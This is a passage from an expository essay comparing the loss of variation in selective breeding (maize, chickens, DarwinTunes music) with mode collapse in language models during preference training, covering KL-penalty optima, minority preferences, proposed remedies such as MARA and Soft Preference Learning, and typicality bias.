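| Oil | 4–6% | 20% | 1% |

The lines selected for high oil or protein were still responding after a century. The low lines stopped responding, but lack of variation had little to do with it. *Heterosis and Hybrid Crop Breeding* attributes the low-oil limit to measurement, because there was almost no oil left to detect, and the low-protein limit to the plant's physiology. A kernel presumably needs some protein to grow.

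At generation 48 the researchers reversed the direction of selection in some lines, and those lines responded quickly. Almost 50 generations of selection for low oil had not removed the alleles for high oil. The researchers could therefore change the criterion without going back to the original seed.

The most likely explanation is that oil content depends on many genes. A cross between the high and low lines at generation 70 revealed at least 50 genome regions that contributed to the difference, and *Quantitative Genetics in the Genomics Era* notes that none accounted for more than 2 per cent of it. Selection changes the frequency of each allele slowly, and as common useful alleles become nearly universal, rare ones become common and supply new variation. Hill cites an analysis that attributes most of the response to variation in the founding plants and some of it to later mutations. Mutation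 seems to have contributed more in flour beetles, which researchers selected for pupal weight over 130 generations. According to *Dearth of polymorphism associated with a sustained response to selection*, the beetles kept changing and lost little genetic variance.

Meat chickens also kept responding to selection, even though their lines lacked so many alleles. Hill compares a 1957 strain, which weighed 0.81 kg at eight weeks, with a 2001 commercial strain, which weighed 3.95 kg on modern feed. At least 80 per cent of such differences were genetic. In the last decade of the comparison, weight was still rising at a similar rate, and its heritability was still about 25 per cent.

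These cases are strong evidence against the idea that selection by one fixed standard soon exhausts a population, but weaker evidence about whether such selection can keep producing new things. Maize with 20 per cent oil is an extreme version of something the breeders were already measuring, and nobody looked for anything else. The collection became more varied only because the researchers ran separate lines with opposite aims. If they had kept only the high-oil line, the range of 1 to 20 per cent would have shrunk to whatever variation remained around 20.

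Rare alleles may also matter most for future needs. Muir and colleagues do not expect their findings to prevent further gains in growth, but they worry about traits that depend on rare alleles, such as resistance to certain diseases. They cite the leaf blight of 1970, which struck American maize because so much of the crop had the same type of cytoplasm (the part of the cell outside the nucleus), a uniformity that had seemed harmless until then.

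### Keeping what selection would lose

Breeders can limit these losses by accepting slightly worse parents. A dairy breeder might use the third-best bull if the two above him are half-brothers of most of the cows. Software can pick the parents for a whole herd, choosing the set with the highest average merit while capping how closely related they are. In the chicken example, breeders would give up some of the 0.09 kg now to get closer to the higher limit later.

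Another way is to spread the same budget over more families. *Optimizing progeny size and number of crosses under genomic selection* found that large families gave a high response at first, because breeders had more siblings to choose among, but the variation within each family soon ran out. With a fixed budget, families of 25 to 50 did better because breeders could make more crosses between different parents.

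Keeping separate lines also preserves alleles, because each line randomly loses a different set. Muir and colleagues note that companies maintain many lines, so this protection works within a company. It weakens when companies merge and drop lines that duplicate each other commercially.

As a last resort, breeders can store the variation that selection leaves behind, as seed, frozen semen or living flocks of old breeds, but they may have little reason to use it even decades later. Muir and colleagues argue for supporting such collections. Hill expects them to contribute little to improvement because the stored animals are so far behind commercial ones. A cross between the 1957 chicken and the 2001 chicken would weigh about 2.4 kg if the effects of the genes simply added up. Breeders would then need several more generations of crossing to get back to modern weights while keeping the one useful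 allele. Muir and colleagues also call this route slow, and describe the alternative, direct genetic manipulation, as controversial.

### Music bred by its listeners

Of these breeders, only those who later took an interest in the flavour of tomatoes were selecting for what people enjoy. DarwinTunes, a website from Imperial College London, applied that kind of selection to music. In *Evolution of music by public choice*, MacCallum, Mauch and colleagues (2012) started with short audio loops that a computer had generated at random and let 6,931 listeners determine which ones reproduced over 2,513 generations.

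The population held 100 loops at a time. Listeners rated each on a five-point scale from "I can't stand it" to "I love it". According to Inside Science, whenever 20 loops had ratings, the program dropped the bottom ten and paired the top ten at random. Each offspring combined code from both parents, with some random mutations. The experiment produced 50,480 loops in all, or about 20 new ones per generation. The program kept half of the rated loops, like the more lenient of the two chicken breeders.

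Listeners gave 85,533 ratings, fewer than two per loop, so a loop's survival often depended on one or two people. Such sparse ratings would slow progress, since a good loop could easily get a rater who disliked it.

To find out whether the music had improved, the researchers had people rate loops from different generations side by side. This avoids comparing ratings given years or generations apart, which may reflect different standards. According to Scientific American's *How Listeners Shape the Evolution of Music*, average appeal rose quickly for about 600 generations and then stayed level for the remaining 1,900 or so.

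The clarity of the chords and the complexity of the rhythm rose with the loops' appeal and levelled off at about the same time. The researchers used these two features to estimate where appeal would be highest, and the loops had not reached that point. The estimate is rough because the two features explain only a small part of what people like in a loop, but it suggests that the music stopped improving before it was as good as it could be.

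MacCallum and colleagues conclude that the most likely cause was poor transmission: offspring differed too much from their parents. If the chosen loops score 0.3 points above the average and their offspring score 0.3 points below their parents, the average stays the same even though listeners pick better-than-average loops in every generation. MacCallum told New Atlas that as the tunes became more complex, mixing the parents' code broke up good combinations, so a loop might inherit two basslines and no tune. Mutation could do similar damage to a delicate arrangement.

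This plateau differs from Robertson's limit, where the best candidates are hardly better than the rest because the variation has gone. In DarwinTunes, the better loops could not pass on what made them better. In the breeder's equation, $h^2$ had fallen, while in Robertson's case $\sigma$ shrinks as well. More variation would not have helped DarwinTunes and might have made things worse.

The music moved towards the familiar. *From Beethoven to Beyoncé*, a review of research on changing tastes, notes that the loops' harmony and rhythm became more like what people commonly find pleasing in Western pop. Armand Leroi, one of the researchers, thought the results sounded like electronic dance music and suspected that the site had attracted people who like it. However, the published measures cover only appeal and two musical features, so they do not show whether the 100 loops became more alike.

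Boredom might have pushed DarwinTunes toward new styles, but the average listener gave only about 12 ratings, hardly enough to tire of anything. All the listeners also voted on one population, as in the Living Image Project, so a style that a minority loved could lose to one that most people found acceptable. Running separate populations for listeners with different tastes would show how much of the plateau, and of the resemblance to pop, comes from pooling their votes.

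*Characterizing the Interaction of Cultural Evolution Mechanisms in Experimental Social Networks* (2025) measured the narrowing more directly, in short melodies that evolved in groups of people. The researchers sorted the melodies by contour, the pattern of upward and downward steps. In one group's plotted history, the contours were fairly evenly represented at the start, but a few types dominated by the end. One of these was among the two types that listeners found most pleasant. A shared taste should produce this pattern, though the plot covers only one group.

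### Which parts of the comparison hold for software

The same calculation applies to any program that breeds from a few favourites. When Sims's users picked one or two pictures from a screen, the equivalent effective population size was one or two. In a biological population, that would remove a half or a quarter of the heterozygosity, respectively, in a single generation. As with the rare feather colours, most of what disappeared would be features the user had not considered.

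Robertson's limit applies less well to Picbreeder, because it covers only the variation present at the start. A Picbreeder lineage begins with a tiny network, and almost everything in the final picture comes from later mutations. A better guide is the formula $V_A = 2N_eV_m$, in which raising the mutation rate fivefold increases variation as much as keeping five times as many parents. Farmers have little control over the mutation rate, but a programmer can change it with one setting.

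DarwinTunes shows a drawback of this substitute. Higher mutation makes offspring less like the parents that people chose, and the loops were already failing to inherit what listeners liked. Scientific American reports that either mutation or mixing might have caused the plateau in appeal, and Leroi wanted to adjust their rates to see whether appeal would rise further. A program can also copy a favourite exactly, without mixing it with another parent, which is not possible when breeding chickens.

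The bigger difference is what happens to rejected forms. A farm has to feed the animals it keeps, so it has to discard most of those it breeds. A computer can easily store every picture or loop it has ever made, and loses one only if it is programmed to delete it. Returning to an old form is also easier. A breeder who uses a 1957 chicken has to dilute decades of progress, whereas a Picbreeder user can branch from an old picture without changing the newer ones.

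An archive still cannot supply what never entered it. Commercial chickens lack half of their ancestors' alleles mainly because the industry left out some breeds at the beginning, and a complete archive of every bird since then would not contain those breeds' alleles. A digital search has the same weakness if its first candidates, or the forms its code can express, leave out something people would later want.

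## Why reward training concentrates a language model's output

Training a language model on human preferences raises the probability of some answers to a question and lowers the probability of others. If one answer ends up with nearly all the probability, the model will write it nearly every time. This can happen even when the reward model is perfect.

### What the training maximises

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) describes preference training in three steps. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to earn more reward. The reward model uses the Bradley–Terry formula, as in Christiano and colleagues' work with robots, so only the difference between two rewards affects the predicted choice. A popular shortcut, direct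 preference optimisation (DPO), skips the separate reward model but has the same ideal solution.

If a model is trained only to maximize its average reward, $\sum_y \pi(y)R(y)$, where $\pi(y)$ is the probability of answer $y$ and $R(y)$ is its reward, it does best by putting all its probability on the single best answer. This is because an average can't exceed its largest value. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) call this distribution collapse in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. They point out that better exploration or a perfect reward wouldn't prevent it, although they concede that someone who wants a translation may care only about the best translation.

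Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference model, which is the model as it stood before reward training:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)R(y) - \beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

The second sum is the KL divergence, and $\beta$ sets its weight. This penalty helps keep the text fluent. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), it also keeps the model near the kind of answer for which the reward model is reliable.

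To find the best distribution, imagine moving a tiny amount of probability from one answer to another. For each unit moved, the objective gains $R-\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ for the answer that receives it and loses the same expression for the answer that gives it up. (A constant appears on both sides and cancels.) At the optimum no such move helps, so the expression must have the same value for every answer. Solving for $\pi$ gives

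$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The ideal model multiplies each reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with reward.

### Three answers and a weakening penalty

Suppose a question has three possible answers. The table shows the optimum for three values of $\beta$. The last column gives the chance that two answers drawn at random will differ.

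| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C | Two draws differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.9 | |
| Reference model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.62 |
| $\beta=1$ | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.17 | 0.62 |
| $\beta=0.1$ | 0.18 | 0.79 | 0.03 | 0.34 |
| $\beta=0.01$ | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

With a strong penalty, training hardly changes the model. At $\beta=0.1$, it multiplies the odds of B against A by $e^{0.2/0.1}$, or about 7.4. At $\beta=0.01$, it multiplies them by almost 500 million, although people still prefer B to A by only 0.2.

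Slocum and colleagues report that developers typically choose a $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.1. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, call 0.001 a common choice. At that value, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the higher-reward answer about $10^{43}$ times as likely as one that was equally likely before training. These values are hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the rewards, since doubling every reward has the same effect as halving $\beta$. The formula describes the optimum that training moves toward, but real training stops before reaching it.

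### Equal rewards add no variety

When two answers earn the same reward, the exponential factors cancel:

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)}$$

If the reference model uses one method of solving a problem 15 times as often as another that works equally well, the ideal trained model does too, whatever the value of $\beta$. Novelty search would reward the rarer method for being rare, but in reward training a rarer answer gains on a common one only if its reward is higher. In the example, B's higher reward makes it as likely as A at a $\beta$ of about 0.39.

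Equal rewards are normal in mathematics and programming, where a program checks each answer and gives 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, shows that as $\beta$ shrinks towards zero, the optimum for such rewards approaches the reference model with the wrong answers removed. In his example, five answers have probabilities of 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25, and the first three are right. In the limit, those three have probabilities of 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36, so training in this ideal case does not change the variety among the right answers.

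### How a minority disappears

If 60 per cent of people prefer answer A and 40 per cent prefer B, and the reward model fits their choices perfectly, the gap between the two rewards under the Bradley–Terry formula is $\log(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41. At $\beta=0.1$, the exponential factor therefore multiplies the odds of A over B by $e^{\log(1.5)/0.1}=1.5^{10}$, or about 58. If the reference model gave the two answers equally often, the trained model chooses A over B 98 per cent of the time.

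Slocum and colleagues prove the general rule. If a share $p$ of people prefers an answer in a comparison of two, then

$$\pi^*(y)\propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,p^{1/\beta}$$

At $\beta=0.1$, training raises the odds in people's preferences to the tenth power. An 80–20 split becomes 99.9999 per cent to 0.0001 per cent, and even a 55–45 split between two synonyms becomes 88–12. The minority's share shrinks even though their preferences haven't changed and the reward model has recorded them accurately.

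Preference training of this kind resembles the Living Image Project more than Picbreeder because it combines everyone's comparisons into one reward and then exaggerates the result.

This exaggeration can be useful. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagreed on 37 per cent of comparisons in the data they used, and that other researchers attribute much of this to random error. If B is worse than A but 40 per cent of raters chose it by mistake, a model that nearly always gives A corrects their errors, as a majority vote would. But the formula exaggerates the majority's choice in the same way when raters disagree because their preferences really differ.

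The loss also affects problem-solving. Slocum and colleagues imagine a hard geometry problem where 60 per cent of the preferred solutions use one technique and 40 per cent use another, but only the second works. A model that kept those proportions would have a 99 per cent chance of using the second technique at least once in ten attempts, compared with 16 per cent for a model at the optimum for $\beta=0.1$.

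Their remedy, Soft Preference Learning, splits the KL penalty into two parts. One rewards the model for spreading its probability widely, with weight $\alpha$, and the other penalises answers that the reference model finds unlikely, with weight $\beta$. The ordinary penalty uses the same weight for both. With separate weights, the optimum becomes

$$\pi^*(y)\propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\beta/\alpha}\,p^{1/\alpha}$$

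With equal reference probabilities, $\alpha=1$ returns the 60–40 split exactly, and $\alpha=0.2$ gives 88–12.

Slocum and colleagues tested this on versions of Mistral-7B, a small open language model. They drew 128 attempts at each maths problem and counted it as solved if any attempt was right. On the hardest school-level problems, their method, Soft Preference Learning, beat DPO by 10 per cent and matched DPO's 128-attempt result with 84 attempts. DPO did better on easy and medium problems, where the most likely answer is usually right. Full proportionality did not work best either, because quality fell when $\alpha$ was too high. Users can also get more variety from an ordinary model by raising its temperature, which flattens the probabilities for each word separately, but the text soon becomes incoherent. Soft Preference Learning flattens the probabilities of whole answers, and its text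 stayed coherent at much higher settings.

### Does the penalty prevent collapse?

Korbak and colleagues credit the KL penalty with maintaining the fluency and diversity of the original model. Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) go further in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, which includes an appendix meant to prove that the penalty prevents mode collapse. They derive the same optimum as above and observe that the exponential in it is never zero, so any answer with some probability in the reference model keeps some after training.

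The proof is correct, but its guarantee is very weak. At $\beta=0.01$ in the example, A still has a probability of about three in a billion, so a user would have to ask roughly 300 million times to expect to see it once. Juneja and colleagues themselves note that the optimum concentrates on the highest-reward answers as the penalty weakens.

Korbak and colleagues' claim is better supported, because they compare the penalised model with one trained on reward alone. Similarly, AlphaStar kept more strategies in use when trained with a KL penalty than without one. Such a penalty limits how much of the reference model's variety can be lost in training, and a stronger penalty sets a tighter limit.

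### Turning the penalty round

The usual penalty, reverse KL, averages the log ratio over answers that the trained model gives. Forward KL averages over answers that the reference model gives, so it penalizes the trained model more for dropping one of them. Many researchers therefore expected forward KL to preserve variety.

GX-Chen and colleagues worked out the optimum for the forward penalty:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\beta\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda - R(y)}$$

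where $\Lambda$ is a number slightly above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. For the three answers in the example, this gives 0.21, 0.73 and 0.06 at $\beta=0.1$, and 0.02, 0.97 and 0.01 at $\beta=0.01$. The forward penalty is gentler, and A survives at a probability somebody might notice, but B still takes almost everything. Equal rewards again leave the reference proportions unchanged.

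The expectation that forward KL would help came from a different problem, fitting a simple curve to a complicated one. When a curve with one hump is fitted to a curve with two, it covers one hump under reverse KL and stretches across both under forward KL. A model flexible enough to represent both humps can match the target with either KL. GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that variety depends mainly on the target, which the rewards, the reference probabilities and $\beta$ determine.

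### Changing the reward

Their own remedy changes the target. Developers set a threshold for a good answer and leave rewards below it alone. Above it, they replace each reward with

$$\bar R(y) = R(z) + \beta\,\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

where $z$ is the good answer that the reference model gives most often. The rarer a good answer is in the reference model, the larger its bonus. Putting this reward into the formula for the optimum cancels $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$, so every good answer ends up equally likely. With a threshold of 1.0 and $\beta=0.1$, the three answers in the example get 0.47, 0.47 and 0.07.

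The method does this by ignoring how good an answer is once it passes a threshold. B's reward falls from 1.2 to about 1.05, which is just enough to offset its lower starting probability. This resembles Lehman and Stanley's minimal criterion, which also requires someone to choose the threshold.

GX-Chen and colleagues first tried the method, called MARA, on a toy task in which a language model earned a reward of 1 for answering either "1" or "2". With ordinary rewards, the model ended up giving only one of the two answers in all but one run. With MARA, it gave both about equally often in many runs and still earned nearly full reward.

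They then trained a small chat model on open-ended requests. The table compares MARA with two standard training methods, GRPO and RLOO. A second reward model, not used in training, scored quality. The other columns show the number of distinct kinds of answer and the distance between answers in an embedding.

| Model | Quality | Distinct kinds | Embedding distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
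| GRPO | 1.32 | 3.96 | 0.193 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 3.88 | 0.192 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

The version with the forward penalty scored highest on quality and number of distinct kinds, but it led RLOO by only about two standard errors on each. Embedding distance did not improve. Standard training had barely reduced the number of distinct kinds, so there was little loss to reverse.

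In a test on designing drug-like molecules, MARA found 6,834 different high-scoring molecules and an established method found 6,569, but MARA's molecules spanned slightly fewer structural families. The toy task therefore gives the clearest support, and its rewards and set of right answers were known exactly.

### When training overshoots its own target

In the toy task, both answers earned a reward of 1, so according to the theory the optimum should have kept the reference model's proportions of 1s and 2s. Most runs instead lost one of the two answers, so something in the training must add to the concentration.

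Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, blame the way the model learns from average reward. Each answer's training signal is its probability $p$ multiplied by its advantage $a$, which is how far its reward exceeds the current average. The odds between answers $i$ and $j$ then change as

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j$$

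Suppose a model gives one right answer 50 per cent of the time, another right answer 30 per cent of the time and a wrong answer 20 per cent of the time. The average reward is 0.8, so both right answers have an advantage of 0.2. The first gets a signal of 0.10 and the second only 0.06, because the model produces the second less often. The first answer then becomes more likely relative to the second, which strengthens its signal further.

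The advantage shrinks as wrong answers become rare, so the gap widens more and more slowly. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) analyses a similar model of training and finds that the right answer with the highest initial probability eventually ends up with all the probability, even though every right answer receives the same reward.

Sinha and colleagues overstate their result when they call this outcome inevitable even with a KL penalty. Their theorem covers training on average reward alone, and the other analysis also omits the penalty. With the penalty, the objective has a single best solution, which keeps equally rewarded answers in their original proportions. However, a weak penalty pushes the model only weakly toward that solution, and training may stop long before the push has any effect.

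A real model may also be unable to represent the ideal distribution. Dymetman illustrates this with sequences of three digits, each 0, 1 or 2. A sequence is correct if its first and last digits match, and nine of the 27 sequences qualify. The model chooses each digit based only on the one before it, so it has no access to the first digit when it picks the third.

One way to avoid this problem is to repeat the same digit throughout. At $\beta=0.2$ the trained model gave 000, 111 or 222 97 per cent of the time, and at $\beta=0.1$ it gave 000 alone 97 per cent of the time. The ideal distribution would give almost half its probability to the six correct sequences that don't repeat a single digit. Dymetman found that the same limited model could come much closer to the ideal if it gave more wrong answers. Matching the ideal distribution would require moving 67 per cent of the trained model's probability,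 compared with 37 per cent for the closest model he found.

The model's limits do not fully explain the final drop from three sequences to one. A model that picks its first digit at random and then repeats it is also always right, and it stays closer to the reference model. It therefore scores better on the objective than a model that always writes 000, so training must have got stuck. Dymetman saw the same collapse when he gave the model enough memory to represent the ideal but started training with a weak penalty. Starting with a stronger penalty and then weakening it reduced the collapse substantially.

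The direction of the KL divergence also matters when the divergence is the training objective. Dymetman proposes replacing the usual objective with minimising the forward divergence from the ideal distribution to the model, which penalises the model for every right answer it misses. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) also attributes the collapse to reverse KL, but regards forward KL as impractical because it needs samples from the ideal distribution, and adds a separate distribution-matching term instead. Neither proposal contradicts GX-Chen and colleagues, who considered a flexible model and changed only the penalty that ties it to its reference.

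Sinha and colleagues' own cure divides each reward by how often the answer appears in the current batch of samples. In three kinds of puzzle with a known set of right answers, they measured how much of the set the trained model could produce:

| Puzzle | GRPO | GRPO with divided rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Causal diagrams that fit the data | 16.0% | 43.9% |
| Block structures that fit a view from above | 31.6% | 90.0% |
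| Logical rules that fit DNA observations | 9.5% | 60.7% |

These gains are far larger than MARA's on the chat task. On one molecule task, the change raised the number of good molecules from one to 1,478. But GX-Chen and colleagues report over 5,000 for the same established baseline on a task of the same name, so it evidently performed much worse in Sinha and colleagues' set-up.

The method also has to recognise when two answers are the same, which is easy for diagrams but hard for essays. Without a penalty, it trains the model to give each answer a probability proportional to its reward. The three answers in the earlier example would get probabilities of 0.32, 0.39 and 0.29, which barely reflect what people preferred. This suits rewards of 0 and 1, because wrong answers get zero probability. In ordinary writing, a huge number of mediocre answers earn some reward, so the method would probably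 spread the model's output over many of them.

### A distribution has no descendants

Every result here concerns the distribution of answers to one question. When a user asks again, the model samples from the same probabilities, without keeping an archive or building on its first answer. A rare answer is therefore not lost the way an allele is lost from a flock, and developers who have saved the reference model can still sample from it.

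The stepping-stone argument applies only if a further process stores answers in an archive and makes new ones from them. If that process drew its candidates from the trained model, the concentration of the model's output would determine which answers were likely to reach the archive. At $\beta=0.1$, ten draws would include answer A at least once 86 per cent of the time, and the archive could then keep it permanently. At $\beta=0.01$, ten draws would almost certainly not include it.

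## How much variety language models lose in preference training

In 2023, Kirk and colleagues published an early measurement of how preference training changes the variety of a model's answers. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) reports their results. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the three-step procedure that Slocum and colleagues describe, made a model's summaries less varied, both when it summarised one text repeatedly and across different texts. Several measures of wording and meaning showed this drop. When the task was to follow instructions, however, RLHF made no meaningful difference to variety.

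### Where the variety goes

Preference training is one stage in turning a base model, which has learned only to predict text, into an assistant. It usually follows supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, and many developers then add reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. To separate the effects of these stages, researchers need a developer that publishes the model after each one.

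*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) measured the variety of answers from 13 versions of Olmo 3, an open 7-billion-parameter model. The measure was the average distance between the embeddings of 16 answers to the same prompt, across 15 tasks from arithmetic to story writing. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety.

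| Version | Imitating examples | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | skipped | skipped | −7 | 93% |

Think writes out its reasoning before it answers, which it learned from 2.3 million examples written by two other AI models. That stage alone removed most of its variety, so DPO removed little more. Instruct started from the same narrowed model but then imitated examples from more sources, and some variety came back. DPO then removed 23 points, over a third of what remained. RL-Zero skipped both imitation and DPO and kept nearly all its variety, but it solved only 50 to 61 per cent of school arithmetic problems at the first attempt, against 93 per cent for Think.

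A second family of models gives a similar figure for DPO. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) measured the variety of poems by Tulu 3, an open model with 70 billion parameters. The score was 45.4 for the base model, 20.8 after imitation and 10.8 after DPO. DPO therefore removed about 22 per cent of the original variety, and imitation removed 54 per cent. In both families preference training reduces variety substantially, but it follows an imitation stage that involves no preferences. Human taste also accounts for only part of the preference data, because AI models judged some of the pairs used to train Instruct.

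The trained models lose variety of meaning. In story writing, Karouzos and colleagues found that Think's wording was more varied than the base model's (0.80 against 0.23 on a measure of distinct word sequences), but the distance in meaning between its stories fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The estimated number of distinct stories in 16 samples fell from 6.9 to about 2.6. Yet an AI judge preferred the trained model's stories to the base model's more than 97 per cent of the time.

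Larger models seem to lose more variety. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani and colleagues, 2026) compared released base models with their instruction-tuned versions, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each model wrote stories beginning "Once upon a time", and another model labelled each story's genre, location, main character's name and other features. Larger base models wrote more varied stories, but larger tuned models wrote less varied ones. Springer and colleagues think a larger model more closely fits the narrow set of examples it is tuned on. In their own training runs, adding more examples also reduced variety.

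### Taking the other side on request

A model that gives one view by default can still serve people who disagree, if it can switch when they ask. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, tested whether training also weakens that ability. They used questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers that expressed opposite ends of a cultural scale, such as the one from individualism to collectivism. For each of six scales, they trained two copies of a model, one towards each end. They then asked new questions, first neutrally and then with an instruction to answer from one end or the other.

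After a small part of the first pass through the examples, GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4 all chose the favoured side on nearly every new question. With more training, they increasingly chose it even when told to take the other side. DPO and RLHF had the same two effects, and a weaker KL penalty made both worse. The effects extended to questions about work and family, which the training had left out.

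Most of the failures occurred because the models could no longer tell which answer expressed the view they had been asked for. When Dierking and colleagues trained the final Llama models only to recognise the matching answer, recognition and the ability to switch sides both rose from near zero to over 90 per cent within a few updates, and the default view mostly stayed the same. The speed suggests that the models still had much of the necessary knowledge. But the recognition questions were worded almost like the switching questions, so part of the recovery may come from practice on a similar task. The scoring is also strict, because a question counts only if the model follows both instructions, so a model that always gives its favoured answer scores zero. Some models that failed this test could still argue for the other side in their own words, although further training weakened this ability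 too.

The experiment shows the effect of a completely one-sided signal. Commercial models train on many objectives at once, and the size of the effect in them is unknown.

Dierking and colleagues also propose a remedy. The developer sets a target share $q$ for each view and penalises the model for straying from it. If ordinary training would give a view the share $p$, the best share becomes proportional to

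$$p^{\,1-w}\,q^{\,w}$$

where $w$ rises from 0 to 1 as the penalty gets stronger. In the earlier example, ordinary training turned a 60–40 split into 98–2. With 60–40 as the target and $w=0.5$, the minority answer would get about 10 per cent. A preliminary test of a practical version moved a model's mix of views closer to its target while training increased its reward on a different scale.

### Typicality bias

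At the ideal optimum of preference training, answers with equal rewards keep the proportions they had in the reference model. Zhang and colleagues argue that rewards seldom tie in practice because of typicality bias, raters' tendency to prefer familiar text over equally good but less familiar text. They see the same tendency in psychological research on familiarity, and viewers and listeners often show it too. Zhang and colleagues measure how typical a text is by the probability a base model gives it.

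Zhang and colleagues' main test uses HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and calculated how likely each answer was under two large base models. They report a regression instead of how often the likelier answer was rated more helpful. For each standard deviation by which one answer was likelier than the other, its odds of being rated more helpful rose by a factor of 1.42 with one base model and 1.47 with the other. An answer one standard deviation likelier would therefore be rated more helpful about 59 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if typicality made no difference.

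In four other datasets, they counted directly how often the preferred answer was the one a base model rated likelier. Across five smaller base models, this happened in 51.6 to 61.7 per cent of pairs, where chance would give 50 per cent. The pairs were not matched for correctness, so some of the likelier answers may have won because they were right. In one dataset, the preferences came from GPT-4 rather than people. The rates were lowest for summaries that people had compared, at 51.6 to 56.4 per cent, and with 2,500 pairs the 51.6 per cent could be due to chance.

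The bias is probably real, but the matched test doesn't prove that familiarity itself attracts raters. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, organisation or length, and a base model may well assign a higher probability to the clearer one.

Zhang and colleagues then work out what such a bias would do. Suppose the reward is

$$R(y) = r_{\mathrm{true}}(y) + \alpha\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$$

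where $r_{\mathrm{true}}$ is how good the answer really is and $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias. The optimum multiplies $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$ by $e^{R(y)/\beta}$. The bias contributes the factor $e^{(\alpha/\beta)\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$, which is the same as $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\alpha/\beta}$, so

$$\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{1+\alpha/\beta}\,e^{r_{\mathrm{true}}(y)/\beta}$$

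For equally good answers the last factor cancels, and the reference probabilities are raised to the power $1+\alpha/\beta$. Suppose three such answers have reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If $\alpha=\beta$, the power is 2. The squares are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, and dividing by their sum gives new probabilities of about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. If $\alpha=5\beta$, the first answer's probability rises to about 0.95.

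This bias always breaks ties in favour of whatever was already common. A perfectly accurate reward model would not remove it, because the bias is in the preference comparisons.

It is harder to say how strong the effect of typicality bias is in practice. Zhang and colleagues estimate $\alpha$ at 0.57 and 0.65 using the average log-probability per token (a word or part of one), but their derivation uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For answers of $n$ tokens, the power would be $1+\alpha/(n\beta)$. With $\alpha=0.57$ and $\beta=0.01$, that is 6.7 for a ten-token joke but only 1.3 for a 200-token story. Typicality bias could therefore explain why a model keeps telling one short joke, but by this estimate it explains much less of the sameness among long texts. It also can't explain the losses during imitation, when nobody compares answers. Zhang and colleagues call the bias a fundamental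 cause of mode collapse, but their own measurements of Tulu suggest it is one of several causes.

### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, Verbalized Sampling, needs no training. The user asks for, say, five jokes about coffee with their probabilities, instead of one joke. Zhang and colleagues tested it on commercial and open models, generating 30 outputs per prompt with every method. The embedding scores below are averages over the models, and the human ratings run from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

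| Task and measure | One at a time | Five at once | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems, embedding | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Poems, people | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories, embedding | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Stories, people | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes, embedding | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |
| Jokes, people | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

Embedding scores attribute most of the gain in variety to asking for five answers, with or without probabilities. A model writing a list can avoid repeating its earlier answers because they are in its context, much as Earle and colleagues' agents published fewer duplicates when they could remember one step. People's judgments of jokes agreed with the embedding scores, but for poems and stories, people noticed more of a difference when the prompt also asked for probabilities.

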